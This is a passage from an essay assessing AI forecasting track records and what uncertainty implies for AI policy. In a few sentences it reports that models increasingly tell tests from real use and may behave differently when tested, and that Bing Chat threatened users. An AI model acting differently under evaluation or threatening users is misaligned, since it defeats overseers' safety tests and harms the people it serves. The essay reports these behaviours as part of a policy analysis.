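| Luu | A list from Wikipedia | 7% | True as written |

A forecaster's score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have given it zero.

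Karnofsky pooled all the ratings for 2019, which Luu objects to because volunteers skipped different questions. When Luu instead averages the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions are closer to "true" than to "weakly true". But averaging pulls scores away from both ends of the scale. If eight volunteers rate a prediction true (1) and two rate it false (5), the mean is 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share of clearly false predictions from 52% to 30%. Using the most common rating for each prediction, and dropping volunteers who skipped many predictions, gives 14 true predictions instead of 3.

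All the outside graders agree that Kurzweil greatly overrates his own record, but they disagree about whether 30 or 40% is a good score for bold predictions. Luu points out that the predictions Luu had marked correct were mostly tame, such as the continued spread of cochlear implants, while the bold ones failed. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He put the current rate at almost half a year per year, but it was about 0.3 worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

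### Old predictions of human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), the best-known study of past AI timelines, contains an error that changes one of its main conclusions. It analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, some from the 1950s. Experts often disagreed by fifty years or more, which means many of them had to be badly wrong. The study found some support for the joke that AI is always 20 years away, since about a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years in the future. It found little support for a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

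Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this to a misread spreadsheet. The column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and noted that publishing the data had made it possible.

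Armstrong then counted the predictions again, this time by profession. Of the predictions by AGI researchers, 54% put AI between 10 and 25 years away, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So the groups did differ, and AGI researchers were the most optimistic. We can't tell from this count which group was most accurate, because the AI they predicted didn't exist yet.

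The study's comparison with failed predictions has a similar weakness. It found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much like the rest, and presented this as a sign that newer predictions share their faults. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave AI less than 42 years to arrive, so longer forecasts from that year were left out. No forecast could have come true yet, because AI had not arrived.

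Early AI researchers may also have been less overconfident than their reputation suggests. Donald Michie surveyed 63 of them in the early 1970s. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, their answers were not much more optimistic than those in modern surveys, and were more cautious than six early public statements in Armstrong and Sotala's data. People are more likely to remember and repeat a bold public statement than a cautious survey answer, which may help explain the reputation. The comparison with modern surveys is limited because Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

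### Political forecasts 25 years ahead

Philip Tetlock's early research found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that change slowly and rarely, to give forecasters a "sporting chance".

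The participants gave cumulative risks, meaning the chance that an event would happen by each date. Someone who thinks a country has a steady 1% chance each year of acquiring nuclear weapons should say 5% for five years, 10% for ten and 22% for 25. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

This is the best evidence here that expert knowledge can still help with forecasts decades ahead, because the forecasters gave probabilities before anyone knew the answers. It is encouraging for questions like nuclear proliferation, where a weapons programme takes years and specialists can follow its progress. It is less encouraging for AI timelines. Specialists can follow AI's progress too, but it has been fast, and there are no earlier arrivals of AGI to learn from.

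### How AI researchers did on nearer milestones

AI researchers have also predicted nearer events. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school essay. Alexander graded their estimates about seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Their estimates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one result, on the game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% intervals.

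The 2022 survey used the same questions, but its forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the researchers' median dates, and none came later. In three cases, the researchers predicted something that AI had already done. For example, they expected a poker program to beat a world champion in 2027, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT reached five other milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

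Some of this one-sidedness was unavoidable. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The intervals give fairer evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance each of arriving as early as they did. A calibrated group would expect at most about three of the 32 milestones to arrive that early.

Alexander thinks the researchers answered partly by giving a number of years that sounded reasonable, regardless of the current date. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years further into the future. If people always say "about six years" for a medium-hard task, their forecast will look accurate when they are surveyed six years before the breakthrough and badly wrong when they are surveyed a few months before it. The 2016 survey may therefore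 have succeeded partly by luck.

People who specialise in forecasting have found AI hard too. Alexander describes an analysis that compared Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with Laplace's rule of succession. Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The AI questions may simply have been harder.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

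In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test of specialist forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of discussion, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

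AI progressed much faster than most tournament participants expected. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
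| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the logarithmic rule, where lower is better, the superforecasters average 2.60 on these results and the experts 1.55. Multiplying each group's four probabilities makes the outcomes about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts. But faster progress in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, and the ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favor.

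The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better performance on AI seems to reflect optimism about technology in general more than superior knowledge of AI, though experts in different fields answered the two sets of questions.

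Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, a gap that could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

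A rule that always predicts no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks. The overall result shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the mix of questions, since the same rule would have scored very poorly in a tournament made up mostly of AI questions.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely have forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI, with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compared the respondents' median forecasts with the results.

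| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
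| Americans who call computers or technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The medians were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low by 20 percentage points on Cybench. Some of the accuracy on FrontierMath was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a system that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median before the announcement was around 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The combined forecast was almost perfect because the earlier underestimates offset the later overreaction to the news.

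The revenue forecast was the furthest off, with actual revenue 1.9 times the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that combined revenue at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times the survey's figure. Faster growth than people expected accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4 (1.36 × 1.4 = 1.9). Epoch AI attributes most of the error to growth, but by this arithmetic the two errors contributed almost equally.

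Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its systems were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, which gives the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but Epoch AI mentions a 2025 study in which superforecasters and biology experts also drastically underestimated how much AI could help people in biology.

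Respondents who gave 80% intervals were better calibrated than the research on overprecision would suggest. On average, 77% of their intervals contained the answer, ranging from 58% on the revenue question to 87% on the question where they did best. But fewer than half of the respondents gave an interval, and those who did probably took the survey more seriously than the rest. Everyone also answered the same seven questions, so one unusual year could have changed the average a lot.

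In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. It estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. Self-grading deserves some suspicion after Kurzweil gave himself 86%, but this group published a result that counts against its forecast. The grading covers only the scenario's first and least dramatic year.

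### Predicting how much AI helps people work

AI models that score better on benchmarks don't always make people more productive. METR tested this in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers, who brought 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

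Even after finishing, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. This is a reason to be cautious about the large time savings that Anthropic staff report. They use much newer systems, but they are also estimating their own speed.

By contrast, METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither result ruled out zero effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and kept the tasks where it helped most out of the study. The forecasts of a speed-up were clearly wrong about early 2025, but the speed-up may have come later.

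### The direction of the errors

Superforecasters and researchers surveyed in 2022 expected too little progress on AI tests. People who already followed AI closely were about right for 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted too much. Any correction therefore has to depend on whose forecast it is. Moving every AI forecast earlier because "forecasters underestimate AI" would improve the tournament's forecasts but make those in *AI 2027* worse.

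Forecasters have more often expected too much when the result depended on construction, habits or public attention. They were too optimistic about hydrogen, carbon capture and developers' productivity, and they expected Americans to worry about AI sooner than they did. This is probably because an AI company can train a system for a particular kind of test and see the result quickly, while cheap hydrogen requires factories, investors and customers.

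Revenue doesn't fit this explanation. It depends on customers changing their habits, yet it grew nearly twice as much as forecasters who were unusually enthusiastic about AI had predicted. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI becomes more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI finds that the 2025 survey results largely fit this pattern, with revenue as a possible counterexample. One year's surprises are weak evidence for a general rule, so a forecaster should probably widen the range on real-world effects in both directions.

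### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-run questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that accurate short-run forecasters would share a view of the long run, which would show whom to trust about risks later this century.

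This result rules out the claim that the tournament's best forecasters, as a group, had a clearly different view of the danger, but it doesn't prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. With 169 people, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the tournament could easily have missed a weak relationship. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, especially when participants are as evenly matched as these were, and this hides any real connection between skill and views of the danger.

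In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about AGI timelines partly because they disagree about what benchmarks measure. Lifland takes rising scores as a sign that AI is approaching human-level ability, while Erdil thinks they show much less. Both could predict next year's scores correctly and remain decades apart on AGI, so even perfect benchmark forecasts might not show who is right. Testing their views requires a question on which their theories predict different answers, such as how much paid work AI does without supervision.

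The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will score 4.6 on the logarithmic rule, where lower is better, and the experts 2.4. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09. A "yes" would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI. A "no" would barely distinguish the two groups, since both thought it much more likely, and it wouldn't show whether AGI was five or fifty years away.

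## Setting a question aside because it is uncertain

Forecasters' records don't show whether AGI is five years away or fifty, and some people respond by setting the question aside. They may conclude that AGI won't come soon, that AI will turn out fine, or that governments should wait until they know more. Any of these conclusions could be right, but none follows from uncertainty alone.

### From "nobody can predict it" to "not soon"

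Someone who knows only that AGI will arrive within the next hundred years, and considers every year equally likely, should give it a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. A much lower estimate requires a further premise, such as that AGI still needs several discoveries that usually take decades each. That premise may be true, but it is a claim about AI research and needs its own evidence.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in September 1933 without such a premise. He told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". His reason was that the experiments used far more energy than they released. Physicists were transforming atoms by firing protons at them, and very few protons hit their target because the nucleus repels them.

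Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and began to think about neutrons, which have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element absorbed one neutron and released two, each of those could set off another reaction, and the process would keep itself going. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934. He didn't know which element would work, and he failed to find one in his own experiments. It turned out to be uranium, which chemists in Berlin split in December 1938. A team in Chicago ran the first chain reaction four years later.

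Rutherford was right about the method he knew. He mistakenly assumed that nobody would find another. But people retell this story because he was wrong. If eminent scientists had made a hundred such dismissals and 95 had held up, the famous anecdotes would still all come from the five that failed. Most physicists who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were right, and hardly anyone cites them as a lesson in forecasting. Rutherford's case shows that a leading expert's dismissal can fail within ten years. To estimate how often this happens, we would need a sample of dismissals chosen without regard to how they turned out.

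### Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to transform society but thinks nobody can foresee how. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) points out that when printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would lead to. The press made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen would still choose to have the press. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

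He also suspects that long arguments about AI risk make people too pessimistic. Disaster seems the more likely outcome because it is easy to describe in a sentence, while nobody can explain in advance how a society transformed by AI would hold together. This bias is plausible and resembles the one that makes vivid scenarios seem probable.

Cowen expects some readers to ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. In his view, Americans have lived through an unusual period of safety and slow technological change, and that period is ending anyway. Holding AI back would leave them facing an unpredictable world without AI's benefits, which might include help with other threats to humanity. It could also let China take the lead.

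He supports some precautions, such as work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), and has funded some of that work. According to the episode summary in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he objects that worriers are too willing to "reduce freedom and empower the state" because of a risk that is far from certain.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he agreed with Cowen that people would probably survive, but he objected to Cowen's reasoning. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be no reason to stop worrying.

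Alexander looks for a premise that would support Cowen's conclusion. Cowen might mean that the base rate is low, because none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone. Alexander responds with another base rate. By his count, human ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species about a dozen times, and the new species wiped out its predecessors every time. He doesn't trust either figure, and says that anyone who relies on one has to argue for it.

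Cowen might also mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. But anyone can make that number as small as they like by listing additional harmless outcomes. A lack of proof doesn't reduce the chance to zero either. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had studied the question.

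These replies count against Cowen's claim that extinction is a "distant possibility". Each specific scenario can be unlikely even when the chance that one of them happens is not small. If AI could cause extinction in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.3% chance, the total chance would be 30%.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is no better. He thinks a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. But "AI will wipe out humanity", "AI will make humanity rich" and "AI will change very little" are incompatible, and the rule gives them a total probability of 150%. His 33% estimate doesn't depend on this rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question a lot.

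Alexander also says little about Cowen's argument that standing still isn't an option. This argument is the stronger part of Cowen's case because it doesn't depend on AI turning out fine.

### Uncertainty about the remedy

If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can foresee the effects of restricting it either. Suppose supporters of a pause expect it to cut the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, but it might instead raise that chance by two points by giving the lead to less careful developers. If the pause has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of hurting, the expected reduction is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2, or 0.4 points. That is one-fifth of what the supporters expected, while the pause's other harms, such as delayed medicines, stay the same.

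The pause could still be worthwhile, because lowering the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by 0.4 percentage points avoids 32 million expected deaths. But this version of Cowen's argument is sound, and people who call for drastic action because AI is unpredictable often overlook it.

Doubt about side effects weakens the case for alignment research and independent testing less than the case for a pause, because research and testing are less likely to backfire. The same doubt applies to Cowen's reasons for going ahead. He predicts that AI could extend American dominance and that no international agreement is possible, even though he thinks nobody is good at predicting the medium-term effects of radical technologies.

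He can still appeal to the good record of earlier inventions, which is some evidence that inventions are usually safe. But it is weaker evidence than an ordinary safety record, because if an invention had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to count it.

### When more uncertainty means more expected harm

*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) shows that greater uncertainty about how much the planet will warm means greater expected damage, provided that damage is a convex function of warming, meaning that each extra degree does more damage than the one before. Uncertainty about the climate, which opponents of cutting carbon emissions have often cited, is then a reason to cut them.

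A simple example shows why. Let harm equal the square of severity. A certain severity of 3 causes a harm of 9. An even chance of 1 or 5 has the same average severity, but the expected harm is (1 + 25)/2, or 13. The bad case adds 16 to the harm and the good case takes away only 8. For this function,

expected harm = (average severity)² + variance of severity

The variance of 4 accounts for the increase in expected harm from 9 to 13. Widening the gap to an even chance of 0 or 6 raises the expected harm to 18.

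The result depends on the shape of the function. The table compares the same two situations under different assumptions.

| How harm depends on severity | Severity certain to be 3 | Even chance of 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Square of severity | 9 | 13 |
| Equal to severity | 3 | 3 |
| Square root of severity | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Square of severity, but never above 16 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 100 if severity reaches 4, otherwise 0 | 0 | 50 |
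| 100 if severity reaches 2, otherwise 0 | 100 | 50 |

A ceiling on harm is realistic if extinction is the worst thing AI could do, and in this example it is enough to reverse the result. The last two rows treat catastrophe as a threshold. Learning that the estimate is shaky should worry someone more if they expect AI to stay just below the threshold, and less if they are convinced AI will cross it. Uncertainty therefore isn't always a reason for more alarm.

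For AI timelines, convexity most plausibly applies to the time people have to prepare. Suppose the harm from AGI equals 1 divided by the number of years people have to prepare. If AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, the harm is 0.10. If it is equally likely to arrive in two years or eighteen, the average wait is still ten years, but the expected harm is (1/2 + 1/18)/2, or about 0.28. Expected harm is higher because losing eight years of preparation adds much more harm than gaining eight years removes. The formula is invented, but early years of preparation probably do achieve more than later ones.

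The same mathematics applies to benefits. If the benefit of AI is the square of its capability, uncertainty about that capability also raises the expected benefit from 9 to 13. We can't judge from convexity whether going ahead is wise without also comparing how steeply the harms and benefits rise.

Another reason to welcome uncertainty about ordinary inventions is that people can abandon the failures. A product with an even chance of gaining or losing 10 is worth nothing on average to a company that has to keep selling it. If the company can drop a failure at no cost, the same product is worth 5, and a riskier one with an even chance of gaining or losing 20 is worth 10. Cowen's optimism about technology makes good sense in such cases, but it is much less convincing for a technology that people might be unable to switch off or withdraw.

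### Waiting for the uncertainty to clear

Ord's article for Forethought describes a mayor who hears from experts that a volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, so the mayor carries on as if it won't. Ord expects many government ministers to treat AI timelines this way, choosing whichever credible date suits them.

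A simple calculation shows the mayor's mistake. Suppose an eruption has a 20% chance of happening and would do 100 units of damage, and preparations costing 5 units would halve that damage. The preparations would prevent 10 units of damage on average, so they are worth the cost even though they will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

AI is a harder case than the mayor's. The mayor's experts agree on the 20% and the town knows how to evacuate, but ministers dealing with AI have neither an agreed probability nor a known response. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject probabilities of AGI risk altogether. Ord advises respecting every plausible outcome. A minister who follows that advice still has to decide how much to spend on each outcome, but can't plan for only one.

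A more careful mayor might promise to act once the danger is clearer. This assumes that better information will arrive while the good options are still open. If the town needs a second road out and the road takes two years to build, tremors a week before the eruption come too late. Ord thinks the uncertainty about AI is similarly very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is upon us, when only hasty responses will be possible. Waiting therefore means relying on some of the bluntest and least effective measures available.

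This may be too pessimistic about the flow of information. METR's findings about Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to give TED-AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, which is more than a year's notice if they are right. A year is still short for a legislature. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Waiting makes more sense for measures that a government can introduce quickly, provided the delay does little harm.

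### Demanding evidence before policy

Bengio, Clare and their colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks builds up slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report, which had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, makes no policy recommendations.

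Acting early has already caused some trouble. Under several governance schemes, an AI system needs extra precautions if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a system by using more computing power when it answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Waiting is also risky with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't recall them if a serious problem comes to light after release.

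In 2025, several AI developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This was a middle course between omitting the safeguards until the models were proven dangerous and withholding the models until they were proven safe. The safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent.

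More testing won't necessarily settle such questions, because a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to.

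Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is also biased, because companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of unprecedented harms until they happen. For example, after Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A record of past successes can also hide a large risk. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth flight, and Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 11 chance of failure after nine successes.

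Casper and his co-authors also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run its campaign to delay action and later called the demand for scientific proof a formula for inaction. Like Rutherford's speech, the tobacco case is weak as a general lesson because we now know the warnings were right. It shows that an industry can exploit a demand for evidence, but such a demand may be reasonable in other cases.

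Their main proposal depends on the distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

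By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a national AI institute. Bengio and colleagues say that China, the European Union and the United States have since begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting, though it is too early to tell how useful these will be.

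Casper and his co-authors think such rules would cost little because the largest developers had already promised to do much of what the rules require. But they don't estimate the cost, and the largest companies' promises are little evidence of the burden on smaller ones. A threshold that exempts smaller developers would partly answer this objection.

They direct some of their criticism at a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They call its milestones too vague to act on and object that five of its authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the article's argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

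The two groups disagree less than the criticism suggests. In the passage that Casper and his co-authors quote, Bommasani and his colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal", and a duty to report incidents commits a government to very little. In the same 2024 article they also called for a registry, monitoring and incident reporting, although they didn't say how regulators should bring these about. Bommasani and many of those colleagues have since recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Both groups would gather information now and ask for stronger evidence before imposing restrictions that are costly or hard to reverse.

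Governments can respond to evidence faster if they decide in advance which findings will trigger which response. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. These if-then commitments fail if tests miss the trigger, which could well happen because some models behave differently when tested. The response must also be ready, just as the mayor's evacuation plan needs the second road.

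## Whether probabilities for unprecedented events can guide decisions

If-then commitments delay expensive measures until a specified condition is met. A government still has to decide how much to spend before then, and the textbook method is to multiply the harm of each outcome by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. For human extinction caused by AI, there is no record of past cases from which to calculate that probability. Critics say the available guesses are too poor to use in policy, and decision theorists have developed several rules that don't require one exact probability for each outcome.

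### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't mind companies or academics using forecasts of AI risk. They object to governments using such forecasts to restrict people's freedom. A government that limits the release of open AI models has to justify this to the people who would have benefited from the models, and a forecaster's estimate of a 10% risk doesn't justify it unless the forecaster can explain where the estimate came from.

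An insurer can explain its estimates by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Extinction from AI has no similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, because neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

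A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate from thousands of small impacts roughly how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

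### How far the estimates differ

Their main evidence is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The table shows the participants' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to zero to read from the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' 75th-percentile forecast is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' 25th. Even among the experts, the 75th percentile is 48 times the 25th. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

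According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear war. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect a general outlook on danger. The pattern may be reasonable, though, since someone who thinks civilisation is fragile should worry more about all three.

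Wording affects these estimates too. A reader of the announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could change a median of 3% substantially.

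Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasters overlap with the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about extinction. The tournament supports this suspicion more for the experts than for the superforecasters, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

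They also argue that the logarithmic rule encourages high estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong. But under this rule, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000 does best on average by reporting the mean, about 5%. The mean is also the right number for comparing expected costs and benefits, so the rule doesn't introduce a bias.

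Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters if they had to trust one group, because earlier research found that people trained in forecasting beat specialists. But the specialists did better in the tournament's first results on AI, which were published after their essay.

### Testing forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether to trust their estimates of very small risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same, except that they exaggerate any risk below 1% by reporting it as 1%. By their calculation, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for the first to have a 95% chance of the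 better score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions. Much of the difference between their scores is luck, since one may get harder questions or more surprising outcomes. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on the 99% where they agree, and that luck cancels out. Narayanan and Kapoor don't calculate this case, but it is fairly easy to work out.

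Let ε be the lowest probability the cautious forecaster will give, and consider a question whose true probability p is below ε. Let d be the cautious forecaster's logarithmic score minus the perfect forecaster's. Lower scores are better, so a positive d favours the perfect forecaster. If the event doesn't happen, d is about ε − p. If it happens, d is ln(p/ε), which is negative because the cautious forecaster gave the event a higher probability. For small ε, the expected value is therefore

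p ln(p/ε) + ε − p

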